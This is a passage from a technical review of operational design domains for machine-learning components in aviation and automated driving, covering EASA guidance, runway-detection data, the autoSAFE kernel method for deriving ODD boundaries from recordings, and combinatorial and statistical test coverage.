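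The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a similar scheme in its March 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, but its terms differ from those for road vehicles. EASA's "operational domain" covers the conditions in which a whole system "is specifically designed to function as intended", so it corresponds to the ODD of a car feature. EASA reserves "operational design domain" for what it calls an AI/ML constituent, a learned component made up of one or more trained models and the ordinary programs that prepare their inputs and process their outputs.

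According to EASA, the component needs its own operational design domain (ODD) because a description of the whole system isn't detailed enough for choosing training data. Engineers use the component's ODD to select, collect and prepare the data, and later to monitor the data the component receives in operation. EASA also wants the permitted range of one parameter to depend on another where appropriate, which would let engineers exclude impossible combinations such as take-off at 15,000 ft.

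EASA's definition of this lower-level ODD, which Dario and colleagues quote, keeps the phrase "including but not limited to" from J3016, so the list of conditions is as open-ended for a single component as it is for a car.

Kaakai and colleagues start by describing the operating conditions as parameters with permitted ranges and, where relevant, a record of how often the values occur. They sort the parameters into three groups:

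- **Environmental parameters** lie outside the aircraft. They include temperature, wind and rain, and for optical sensors also brightness, contrast and blur.
- **Operational parameters** describe the aircraft itself, such as its altitude, speed and pitch.
- **System health parameters** state whether the system must also work with worn parts or failed sensors.

Brightness, contrast and blur are closer to the network's input than anything in the road taxonomies. Listing them moves part of *u* into *c*. Listing the health parameters does the same for the state of the equipment, which J3016 keeps out of the ODD. A failing camera changes the network's inputs whatever the weather. Torens, Schirmer and Durak point out in *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain* that sensors and controllers have their own operating limits, much like a learned component's ODD.

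Engineers then allocate all or part of the system's domain to each lower layer. A layer's ODD may match the system's domain, be smaller because only part of it is feasible, or be larger to provide a margin. The take-off example shows what happens when two layers differ:

| Layer | Mach number | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Learned component | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| Neural network inside it | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft |

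The developers in this example have too few recordings of take-offs below sea level to train the network on them. The component still has to work there, so an ordinary program has to send those inputs to an alternative function instead of the network. The tester must therefore check that the component responds correctly at −500 ft and that the response does not come from the network.

The outer boundary can also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the developers overlooked these aircraft, they will discover the missing requirement in service and have to raise the Mach limit, perhaps to 0.5.

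The more difficult error occurs when an input satisfies every listed parameter but would have been outside the ODD if the engineers had listed one more. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs "novelty" data and give the hot-day take-off as an example. They concede that monitoring in operation may not detect these inputs, because engineers who could detect the relevant feature would already have made it a parameter. Their main remedy is to identify the parameters carefully during development. Output checks may also catch some of the consequences if the network's response is outside its permitted range.

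Adding layers gives engineers a place to record a limit that concerns only the network, and a rule for which part of the system must act when an input exceeds that limit. It doesn't remove the problem of unlisted properties.

### Standards for the component's ODD

In 2023, Kaakai and colleagues wrote that aviation standards contained no process for developing a component's ODD, validating it or verifying its coverage. EASA's guidance sets objectives for the ODD, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, finds that the guidance does not explain how to write one. The paper proposes a set of tables for doing so. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025), a thesis with the same aim, bases its tables on ISO 34503, applying a road taxonomy to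 individual aviation components.

SAE International and EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards, are preparing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft systems that use machine learning. Kaakai and colleagues expected the standard to use their categories as reference terms. EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Slides from the two organisations' committees, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), had given a target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments on the first ballot.

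The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and don't change afterwards, and it will exclude aviation's two most critical assurance levels. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, developers will set requirements for performance, data quality and process at the system level and treat the learned component as one bounded unit. The draft, including any requirements it may set for a network's inputs, does not yet bind developers.

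EASA proposed formal specifications on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech civil aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

PAS 8800 is ISO's specification on safety and artificial intelligence for road vehicles. Kaakai and colleagues cite it as a document in development and regard its definition of an ODD as consistent with those in PAS 1883, UL 4600 and the draft of ISO 34503. These definitions describe the conditions in which a vehicle operates, so they do not by themselves bound the values that a network receives. Kaakai and colleagues did not adopt the road standards for aircraft, partly because aviation demands stricter assurance and already has its own engineering practices.

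### Runway images and a landing cone

Landing by camera is a good test of the layered approach because the conditions are narrow but the input is still an image. In the system Dario and colleagues study, a network finds the runway in a picture taken as the aircraft approaches, and the system calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in it.

Following earlier work by Cappi and colleagues, they define the ODD with four conditions. The runway must have distinctive markings, it must be fully visible, the weather must be clear and in daylight, and the aircraft must be within the "landing approach cone" of exactly one runway. Six numbers define the cone:

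| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

These parameters describe where the camera is and which way it points, so engineers can use geometry to translate them into limits on the image and write down this part of *g*. For example, take a runway 45 m wide, seen straight ahead by a camera with a 60-degree field of view and images 1,920 pixels wide. The near end of the runway is about 13 pixels wide at three nautical miles and about 505 pixels wide at 0.08 nautical miles. A program can check whether a detected runway has a plausible size for its distance. But the ODD doesn't state the runway's width, and a 60 m runway is about 18 pixels wide at the far limit.

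The training images come from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset. Its training set has 12,212 synthetic images generated with Google Earth Studio. Dario and colleagues checked the recorded positions against the cone and found that only 7,868 of the images, about 64%, were inside. For a network trained on the whole set, the other 4,344 would belong in the lower left cell of the earlier table, in distribution but outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues removed those images before training.

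The 64% figure refers only to the cone. Each LARD image comes with the airport, the runway, the aircraft's position and attitude and an estimated time of day, but no record of weather or lighting. The share that meets all four conditions is at most 64%.

An image can also fall outside the ODD unnoticed if the relevant condition isn't recorded. To compare ways of monitoring the network, Dario and colleagues altered some test images, including by adding artificial fog. Fog violates the ODD's requirement for clear weather, but it doesn't change the recorded position, so a program that checks only position still classifies the aircraft as inside the ODD.

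Removing the images outside the cone left 6,410 for training, which show 22 runways, and 1,458 for validation, which show five others. Each runway appears in only one group because images of the same runway are so similar that splitting them would leak information between the groups. The data cover *c* and *u* unevenly, with thousands of combinations of the six listed numbers but only 22 examples of how a runway and its surroundings look. Another thousand approaches to the same runways would cover the cone more densely but teach the network very little about a runway in a desert or beside a harbour.

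### Frequencies as well as a boundary

Even if engineers found a boundary that contained exactly the right inputs, they would need more information to predict how often a network will fail inside it. Pai (2025) shows why in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, using a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign.

A trained network that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same input. It is therefore always right or always wrong about a particular image, and chance enters only through which images it receives. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of receiving input *x*, then:

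```
P(failure) = sum of p(x) over all inputs x that the network gets wrong
```

The boundary determines which inputs are in the sum, but not how much each of them counts.

Pai's system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety assessment requires the chance of missing a sign to be below 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation. Pai therefore allows the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images. If misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 images is about 0.5 in 10,000, which leaves a margin.

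Now suppose a network misses 1% of signs in ordinary light and 30% when a low sun shines into the camera, and the ODD includes both conditions. The same network can pass at one airport and fail at another:

| | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi operations with low sun | 5% | 40% |
| Average misses per image | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Meets the 10% requirement | yes | no |

Even at airport A, the average is misleading, because low sun lasts for a whole taxi operation and the difficult images come together. If the network misses the sign in each image with a probability of 30%, the chance of at least seven misses in 12 images is about 3.9%. If 5% of taxi operations take place in low sun, the system misses a sign in about 19 of every 10,000 operations. That is nearly ten times the limit, even though the network easily meets its requirement for single images.

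Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He assumes independence when setting requirements but not when verifying them, and he wants developers to test the component on realistic sequences and measure its rate of missed signs per taxi operation. The network at airport A would fail that test. A useful description of the inputs therefore has to include how common each condition is and which conditions persist together.

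Pai treats a careful description of the input distribution as part of defining the ODD. He also warns that the failure rate can change if the distribution drifts, even when the network stays the same. Wiesbrock takes a similar position on testing. A claim of 99.9% accuracy refers to the mix of cases where the network is used, so tests have to be representative as well as complete. Otherwise a developer and a tester can both work carefully and get different accuracy figures for the same network.

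*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) holds that the input distribution for automated driving on public roads can never be perfectly characterised, and uses the failure rate on a measured sample instead. How well that rate predicts failures on the road depends on how closely the sample resembles the inputs received there.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a way to depend less on a single estimate, which is to train a component until its risk is below a limit for a whole range of possible distributions. In the taxiing example, developers could require the system to meet its limit in low sun considered separately. The requirement would then hold at both airports, however often the sun was low. But developers can set such a requirement only for a condition that somebody has identified, not for a property that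 remains in *u*. Recorded data can help uncover such properties and estimate how often each condition occurs. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) goes further and derives the boundary itself from data.

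## Deriving the boundary from recorded data

Experts can usually state the range of a single parameter, such as a car's top speed or an aircraft's maximum altitude, but they find it much harder to state how the permitted range of one parameter depends on the others. *Iterative Scenario-Based Testing in AI-based Based Systems in Aviation* (Lukic et al., 2023) describes such dependencies as part of an ODD. An aircraft's landing speed, for example, depends on the weather and visibility. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen et al.) argues that dependencies like this are almost impossible to define in advance when they involve a process as complex as weather. Recordings of past landings already contain the dependency, because the pilots chose speeds to suit the conditions, so a program might recover it from the recordings.

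Wiesbrock still relies on experts, who state how common each condition is by itself, such as how often it rains, and describe dependencies as simple functions, such as temperature rising in summer. An algorithm then calculates the probability of every combination, so the experts don't have to write long tables of conditional probabilities. But someone still has to know that a dependency exists. Christensen and colleagues try to find the permitted combinations without that knowledge.

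### Ranges, polytopes and hulls

The simplest boundary gives each parameter a minimum and a maximum, which makes a rectangle for two parameters and a box for more. A polytope also has flat sides, but they can slope, so one parameter's limit can depend on another's.

Nenchev (2025), in *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles*, uses a polytope as the ODD of an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. If *h* is the gap in metres and *v* the car's speed in metres per second, two of the limits are:

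```
h ≥ 5
h ≥ 0.9 × v
```

The car's speed must also be between 1 and 130 km/h. Up to 20 km/h, the first limit is stricter, so the gap must be at least 5 m. At 130 km/h, the second limit requires a gap of at least 32.5 m. A box with the same minimum gap and maximum speed would allow the car to follow 5 m behind another at 130 km/h.

An engineer can write this polytope down because the following-distance rule is known. A polytope has flat sides, so it can only approximate a curved limit such as braking distance, which grows with the square of speed. A region with holes or separate parts requires a union of several polytopes.

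When nobody knows the rule, a program can compute a polytope from recordings. The usual choice is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every recorded point. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points.

The hull can erase a dependency that the recordings were supposed to reveal, such as the one in the earlier example of a car limited to 70 km/h on dry days and 40 km/h in rain. With rainfall on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis, the dry recordings might run up the vertical axis from 0 to 70 km/h, and the rainy ones might fill a rectangle up to 2 mm/h and 40 km/h. The upper edge of the hull then runs straight from (0, 70) to (2, 40). At 1 mm/h, the hull allows speeds up to 55 km/h, although nobody drove faster than 40 km/h in rain.

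*A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an even simpler case, in which all the data lie on a circle and the hull includes the empty middle. The hull has the same fault in the eight case studies in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020), where it covers holes in the data and the gaps between separate clusters.

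With many parameters, the hull instead excludes too much. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that when there are more dimensions than recorded points, a new point almost never falls inside the hull. The hull would then exclude nearly everything new, including conditions very similar to the recordings.

### A region built from kernels

Christensen and colleagues build the region from many small pieces, one around each recording. Their open-source tool, autoSAFE, starts with samples that someone has labelled as inside the ODD and, if available, samples labelled as outside it. The paper calls these "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution", but the labels refer to membership of the ODD, not to a network's training data. The procedure has six steps:

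1. **Set some inside samples aside.** The tool reserves a random selection for choosing the threshold in the last step.
2. **Remove near-duplicates.** If several samples differ by less than the recording equipment can resolve, the tool keeps one. The samples that remain are the anchor points.
3. **Give each anchor a local affinity.** This is a number that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance, following a bell-shaped curve called a kernel. The tool sets the kernel's width from the spacing of the anchors, so anchors with close neighbours get wider kernels than isolated ones.
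4. **Combine the local affinities.** If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the local affinities at a point, the combined affinity is:

```
A = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)
```

5. **Shrink kernels that reach known outside samples.** The developer sets a maximum affinity for these samples. The tool finds the outside sample with the highest affinity, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats this until every outside sample is below the maximum.
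6. **Choose the threshold.** A point counts as inside the ODD if its affinity is at least the threshold. The developer decides what share of valid conditions the tool may wrongly exclude, and the tool derives the threshold from the samples set aside in the first step.

For the last step, suppose there are 99 reserved samples and the developer accepts 10% false exclusions. The tool sorts the samples by affinity and uses the tenth lowest value as the threshold. The probability that a future inside sample falls below the threshold is then at most 10%, if that sample comes from the same source as the reserved ones. This doesn't limit how many outside conditions the tool wrongly admits.

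### Two anchors on a line

In a simple example with one parameter, the anchors are at 0 and 2 and each kernel has a width of 1, so the local affinity at distance *d* is exp(−*d*²/2). The threshold is 0.5.

| Point | Affinity to the anchor at 0 | Affinity to the anchor at 2 | Combined affinity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.845 | inside |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.135 | 0.136 | outside |

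There is no recorded point at 1, but the tool accepts it because two anchors are near enough. If the anchors were at 0 and 10, the combined affinity at the midpoint would be less than 0.00001, and the tool would reject it. A convex hull would accept the midpoint in both cases.

Suppose we now add a known outside sample at 3, where the affinity must be at most 0.1. Its affinity is 0.611, mostly because of the anchor at 2. If each step halves the variance of that anchor's kernel (the square of its width), the affinity at 3 falls to 0.375, then 0.145, then 0.029, and the tool stops. The point at 1 is still inside, with an affinity of 0.614, but shrinking the kernel also removes some of the region around the outside sample. The point at 2.5, which nobody labelled, has dropped from 0.888 to 0.396 and is now outside.

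The combined affinity also depends on how many anchors are nearby. If nine more anchors lay almost exactly at 2 and the kernels kept their width, the affinity at 4 would rise from 0.136 to about 0.77, and the point would count as inside. The boundary would move outwards even though the recordings extended no further than before. Christensen and colleagues found this effect in a test region 10 units across. With fixed kernel widths, the computed region extended 1.0 unit beyond the true boundary with few anchors and 3.4 units with many. When the tool adjusted the widths to the spacing of the anchors, this distance shrank to 0.1 units.

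### Results on synthetic regions

To measure accuracy, Christensen and colleagues defined five regions whose true boundaries they knew. Four were two-parameter shapes: a square with a corner cut off, a ring, a pair of separate discs and a banana shape. The fifth had five parameters. They drew 1,000 anchors from each region and tested the resulting boundary on 100,000 points from a box twice as wide as the space containing the region.

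They compared autoSAFE with the convex hull and five other one-class methods, which learn a region from examples of what belongs in it. Kernel density estimation measures how densely the examples lie around a point, and a Gaussian mixture describes them as a few bell-shaped clusters. The nearest-neighbour method uses the distance to nearby examples, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the examples. An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest.

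Each score is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, and a perfect method scores 1. Precision is the share of admitted points that belong to the region, and recall is the share of the region's points that the method admits.

| Region | autoSAFE | Kernel density | Gaussian mixture | Nearest neighbours | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
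| Cut square | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.988 |
| Ring | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.817 | 0.918 | 0.901 |
| Two discs | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.482 |
| Banana | 0.970 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.337 | 0.821 | 0.332 |
| Five parameters | 0.856 | 0.692 | 0.882 | 0.854 | 0.868 | 0.675 | 0.632 |

AutoSAFE is never the most accurate method, though in two dimensions it is always close to the best. Its scores are almost the same as those of plain nearest-neighbour distance. Christensen and colleagues don't claim better accuracy, but argue for the method because it gives the same region whatever the order of the samples, excludes samples known to be outside, and produces a bounded score that can be used in a safety argument.

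The hull does badly on the discs and the banana, as expected. On the ring, its comparison with autoSAFE depends on the measure. The overlap between the hull and the true ring, divided by their combined area, is 0.898, slightly better than autoSAFE's 0.892 at a threshold of 0.5. The hole takes up only a sixteenth of the outer disc, so filling it in lowers the hull's score only slightly. But the points the hull wrongly admits lie farther outside the ring, on average 0.358 units from the boundary compared with 0.144 for autoSAFE. A tester who cared about the hole would prefer autoSAFE despite its lower overlap.

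With a threshold of 0.5, autoSAFE admitted 86% of the points it should have excluded from the five-parameter region, because many small contributions add up in five dimensions. The calibrated threshold works much better. In tests on the cut square, the ring and the five-parameter region, the tool wrongly excluded between 9.9% and 10.4% of valid points when the target was 10%. It correctly excluded at least 93.6% of outside points across all the targets tested.

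### An aircraft collision-avoidance system

The practical test used two simplified versions of a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The vertical version advises climbing or descending, and its ODD has four parameters: the altitude difference, the aircraft's own vertical speed, the time to closest approach and the previous advice. The horizontal version's ODD has seven parameters. Christensen and colleagues built the regions from 622,110 anchors for the vertical version and 385,925 for the horizontal one, then checked a million points against each known ODD.

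| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test points inside the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Precision | above 99% | above 99% |
| Recall at the calibrated threshold | 59.2% | 46.1% |

When the tool classified a point as inside, it was almost always right. But it rejected about 41% of the valid points in the vertical version and 54% in the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the known ODDs. More recordings of the same kind would not have helped much. In the vertical version, at the lowest threshold tested, 5,000 randomly chosen anchors gave the same 63% recall as all 622,110.

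This experiment is a weak test of the method's main purpose, discovering dependencies between parameters, because the known ODDs are plain boxes in which no parameter's limit depends on another's. For the vertical version, three range checks and a list of nine permitted advisories reproduce the known ODD exactly. The experiment does show that the method handles large datasets and rarely admits points from outside the box.

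In a second experiment, closer to the problem, Christensen and colleagues cut a block out of the vertical ODD, covering altitude differences of up to 300 ft within eight seconds of closest approach. A hull of the remaining data admitted 54.7% of held-out points from the block. AutoSAFE admitted only 4.2% without outside samples from the block, and 0.55% with them. One run with 20,000 anchors and 62,192 outside samples took 4,389 shrinking steps and changed 235 kernels.

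### What the convergence proof assumes

Christensen and colleagues also prove that, as the number of anchors grows, the total volume where the computed and true regions differ shrinks to zero.

The proof assumes that the true region is bounded, has some volume and has no infinitely sharp points on its boundary. The number of parameters must be fixed and at least two, and the samples must be drawn independently and uniformly from the whole region. The result applies to any fixed threshold and to kernels that the tool has not shrunk to exclude outside samples.

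Recordings from vehicles rarely meet the assumption about samples. A car that records its state ten times a second produces long runs of nearly identical samples, and it may spend hours at one speed on a motorway and only seconds in a hailstorm. Removing duplicates shortens the long runs, but if the fleet never enters part of the true region, the computed region will lack that part however long the recording continues. A developer also can't tell from the proof how many samples are needed for a given accuracy.

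The paper's test for comparing two ODDs needs similar care, because it counts them as similar if the system produces the same set of outputs in both, ignoring input sets of zero volume. The vertical system has only nine possible outputs, so two ODDs in which all nine occur would count as similar even if one covered half the altitudes of the other. Christensen and colleagues leave refinements, such as comparing how often each output occurs, to future work.

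### Who chooses the parameters

Someone must decide which variables to record before the boundary can be calculated. A kernel region built from altitude and Mach number leaves out temperature, so it would give the hot-day take-off described by Kaakai and colleagues the same affinity as a cool-day take-off at the same altitude and Mach number, even though the correct outputs differ.

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, take this objection further. They argue that people describe an ODD in terms that matter to people, while a network responds to arrays of numbers. Fog and rain are hard for human drivers but may not cause the network's errors. One image classifier, for example, labelled street art on a building as a bus. Ryan and McDermid propose querying the trained network instead to find the domain it actually has, then translating the result into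 terms that safety engineers can use. They say they don't yet know how feasible this is.

Adding every parameter that might matter is impractical because the space to be covered grows too quickly. Dividing each of the horizontal system's six continuous parameters into ten steps and allowing for five previous advisories gives five million combinations. The 385,925 anchors could occupy fewer than 8% of them.

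Expert choices also affect how the tool measures distance. In the horizontal system, autoSAFE treats bearings as points on a straight line, so it calculates that 179° and −179° are 358° apart, although the directions differ by only 2°. The tool also has to put feet, seconds and degrees on a common scale, which it took from the ranges of the known ODDs for the aviation tests.

Christensen and colleagues answer that the method is meant to support expert-written ODDs, not to replace them. Experts supply the parameters, and the method derives the connections between them from the data. This division of work is reasonable, but it does not solve the problem of unlisted properties.

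### Where the system has been and where it should work

J3016 defines an ODD by the conditions engineers designed a system for, but recordings only show the conditions somebody operated it in. Suppose a developer designed a feature to handle light snow but not driving at 60 km/h in heavy rain. If the test fleet often drove at that speed in heavy rain and never drove in light snow, a region computed from those drives would include the heavy rain at 60 km/h and exclude the light snow.

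Christensen and colleagues accept this objection. They write that the derived ODD shows where data are dense, "not which operating conditions are safe", and that developers must establish safety separately. A developer can label the fast drives in heavy rain as outside samples so that the tool excludes them. But by adding those labels, the developer is stating what the system is meant to do, and the data could not provide that part of the ODD.

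Distance from the training data may still be a useful warning sign. Schultz and colleagues tested a similar density measure on models that predict the properties of materials. Predictions generally had larger errors and less reliable uncertainty estimates when the input was far from the training data. However, the inputs were short lists of numbers, and Schultz and colleagues had to try four definitions of "inside" because no single correct one exists.

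Another approach records how well the system performed as well as where it was. Salvi, Weiß and Trapp (2024), in *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features*, search for the conditions in which a feature meets its requirements and turn them into readable ODD statements. They report that this improved scalability by 55% for a lane-change assistant, which allowed the assistant to be used in a broader ODD. Because the boundary now depends on performance, the developer again has to fix it before each round of tests. Otherwise no failure could count against the feature, since the boundary could be redrawn to exclude it.

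Nenchev keeps the two ideas separate by computing two regions. The first is the ODD, with its required gaps and speeds. The second is a smaller safe set, the states from which the car can always stay within the ODD, given its brakes, delays and sensor range. A car can be inside the ODD but outside the safe set, for example if it is at the minimum gap and closing quickly. This separation lets an engineer see which required conditions a particular vehicle can't handle. The method needs a physical model of the car, which is available for following distance but not for recognising pedestrians.

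### Whether the monitor needs an ODD of its own

A program that learns the boundary from data can also learn it wrongly. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a framework for learning monitors that predict when a system is about to leave its ODD. If such a monitor is a neural network, it needs an ODD too, because its developers need to know in which conditions they can trust it. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) argues that engineers must hold a monitor to a higher standard than the complex function it watches, but that if the monitor's own decisions rely on machine learning, showing that it is safe may be at least as hard as for the original function.

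Christensen and colleagues give this as their reason for leaving neural detectors out of their comparison. They compute their own region with a fixed formula, without random starting values or a training loop. When they shuffled the samples 20 times, the affinities differed only by rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁵. An engineer can also trace any decision to the nearby anchors and look up the recordings behind them, which is not possible with the parameters of a neural network.

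This makes the monitor much easier to check, but the anchors, the kernel widths and the threshold still come from data. Christensen and colleagues did not test what happens when conditions change between development and operation, or when someone mislabels a sample. Because the affinity at an anchor is always exactly 1, if someone labels a drive on black ice as inside the ODD, the tool will admit those conditions at any threshold.

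## Covering the ODD with tests

Testers have to decide how much of an ODD to test, whether its boundary came from experts or recordings. ISO requires comparing the test scenarios with the ODD to analyse coverage. Coverage could mean testing every value of every attribute, every combination of values, or every combination in proportion to how often it occurs on the road. These aims require very different numbers of tests and support different conclusions.

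### Counting the combinations

The bands in PAS 1883 are enough for a rough count. Rainfall has six levels including none, snowfall has four, wind 13 and light three, and there are seven types of road. Cloud has three bands, but "partly cloudy" covers anything from one to seven eighths of the sky. If testers split that band into few, scattered and broken cloud, as aviation weather reports do, cloud has five bands.

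Thirteen tests can include every value at least once, because each test has a value for all six attributes and none has more than 13. The number of combinations is much larger:

```
6 × 4 × 13 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 32,760
```

Some of these combinations, or cells, are practically impossible. Ruling out rain and snow from a clear sky removes 6,279 of them. A narrow ODD removes far more. A feature that drives only on motorways, in daylight, without snow and in no more than light rain has 130 cells if it accepts any wind and cloud. But adding ISO's four states of lane marking to the full grid raises the total to 131,040, and a real ODD may have dozens of attributes.

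A coverage percentage also depends on the range used as its denominator. The measure in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) uses the lowest and highest values in the test suite as its limits. A suite with no rain above 1 mm/h could score well even if the ODD allows 2.5 mm/h. Limits taken from the ODD don't depend on which tests were run.

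### Covering pairs and triples

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of values of only a few attributes at a time. In pairwise testing, for example, every wind band must occur with every road type, and every rainfall band with every light level, but the tests may omit some combinations of three values. Testers use a covering array, a table of tests that contains all the required combinations.

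| What the tests must include | Tests for the six attributes |
|---|---|
| Every value | 13 |
| Every pair of values | 91 |
| Every triple | at least 546 |
| Every set of four | at least 2,730 |
| Every set of five | at least 10,920 |
| Every full combination | 32,760 |

Covering every pair of values takes 91 tests, because there are 13 × 7 pairs of wind band and road type and each test can include only one. The same 91 tests can cover all the other pairs. *ComOpT* (2021), a tool for testing automated driving, uses optimisation to choose the next scenario, adding as many new combinations as possible while excluding impossible ones.

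Studies at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) between 1999 and 2004 support covering only small sets of factors. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most of the software failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. For instance, a pairwise test would find a failure that occurs only when the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2. NIST recommends covering sets of four to six factors for strong assurance. With only six attributes, covering every set of four could take as little as a twelfth of the tests needed for every full combination, while covering sets of six saves nothing. With dozens of attributes, covering sets of either size takes far fewer tests than covering every full combination.

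Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) state that if no fault takes more than *n* factors to trigger, testing every combination of values for each set of *n* factors is as good as testing everything, at least when each factor has a few discrete values. But nobody can know *n* in advance, so *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) describes covering arrays as a supplement to methods such as random sampling.

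NIST still considers the approach well suited to automated vehicles. The usual coverage measures for safety-critical code count the decisions a program has taken, which means little for a neural network. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* therefore suggests that input coverage may be the only way to judge whether testing was adequate. NIST also cites some experimental support from a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, in which tests covering every triple found all the types of fault in the automated driving functions, while random and search-based testing did not do so in every experiment.

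NIST's example of a rare combination shows that a covering array can miss a dangerous case if its list of factors is incomplete. A car in autonomous mode crashed fatally because of four factors together: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. PAS 1883 has attributes for light and for types of road user, but none for a truck's colour, height or angle. A covering array built from its taxonomy would include trucks under bright skies, but the trucks could be any colour and face any direction.

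A further difficulty is that a covering array may contain only one test for a given combination. One test is enough for an ordinary program if the faulty line runs whenever the combination occurs. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that combinatorial testing uses set theory where machine learning traditionally uses probability. Coverage measures only whether a combination is in the test set, not how often the network fails there.

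### What a run of passed tests proves

Suppose a network must fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, it would pass *n* independent tests in a row with a probability of 0.9999ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the tester needs this probability to be at most 5%:

```
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956
```

Doing this in each of the 32,760 cells takes about 981 million tests without a failure. At one test per second, that is 31 years on one computer or about 11 days on a thousand. Simulation could therefore run that many tests, but it would measure the failure rate on simulated images. The 95% confidence level also applies to each cell separately, so a network that failed in exactly 1 in 10,000 cases in every cell would still pass in about 1,638 cells by chance.

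By the same formula, a single passed test shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in that cell is below 95%.

Even 29,956 passes limit only the average failure rate over the images in a cell. Suppose one image in 100,000 shows an overturned lorry and the network always misses it. There is a 74% chance that none of the 29,956 tests includes such a lorry. The network would then meet its requirement while missing every overturned lorry. The cells describe weather and roads. Dario and colleagues note that boundaries drawn for a whole system don't always align with the boundaries in the data that matter to a learned component.

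*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes using the share of untested combinations of conditions to help estimate the remaining risk. This helps find neglected conditions, but for a neural network the tested combinations carry risk too, because images within the same combination differ.

Testers can reduce these differences by dividing the cells further. Under Wiesbrock's uniformity hypothesis, they can stop once the failure rate is likely to be the same across samples from a class. Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly achieve this systematically with realistic resources and recommends making the classes as fine as possible.

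### Testing in proportion to what occurs

If testers draw their cases at random, in proportion to how often they occur in service, 29,956 failure-free tests support the limit for the whole ODD. They don't have to repeat the tests in every cell. Wiesbrock argues in a September 2026 report that tests of learned components have to work this way, since a network will always make some mistakes and developers can't trace a mistake to a faulty line of code and fix it.

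In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its developer has promised 90% accuracy on photographs taken in Germany. Two testers each choose 1,000 images:

| | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Actual proportions in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The second tester would reject a classifier that meets its promised accuracy, although neither tester marked an image wrongly. Both could have reached 90.7% by weighting their dog results by 3/7 and their cat results by 4/7. Old test results can be reweighted and reused if they include some tests from every relevant class, but weighting does not make up for missing data. The first tester saw only 100 dogs, so the weighted figure has a margin of error of about ±3.1 percentage points, compared with ±1.8 for 1,000 random photographs.

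A covering array has the same fault as the testers' samples, because it contains rare and common combinations in roughly equal numbers. Wiesbrock reports earlier experiments in which even rough statistical models gave significantly better results than combinatorial selection.

### From single frequencies to a Bayesian network

Wiesbrock's solution is a "probabilistically extended ontology", or PEON. An ontology is a structured description of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations, and a PEON adds a probability for every combination. A program calculates these probabilities from the frequencies and dependencies that the modeller supplies:

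1. **Marginal distributions.** The modeller enters how often each class occurs by itself. For wind, it is enough to name a standard family of distributions and its parameters, from which the program calculates the share of each band.
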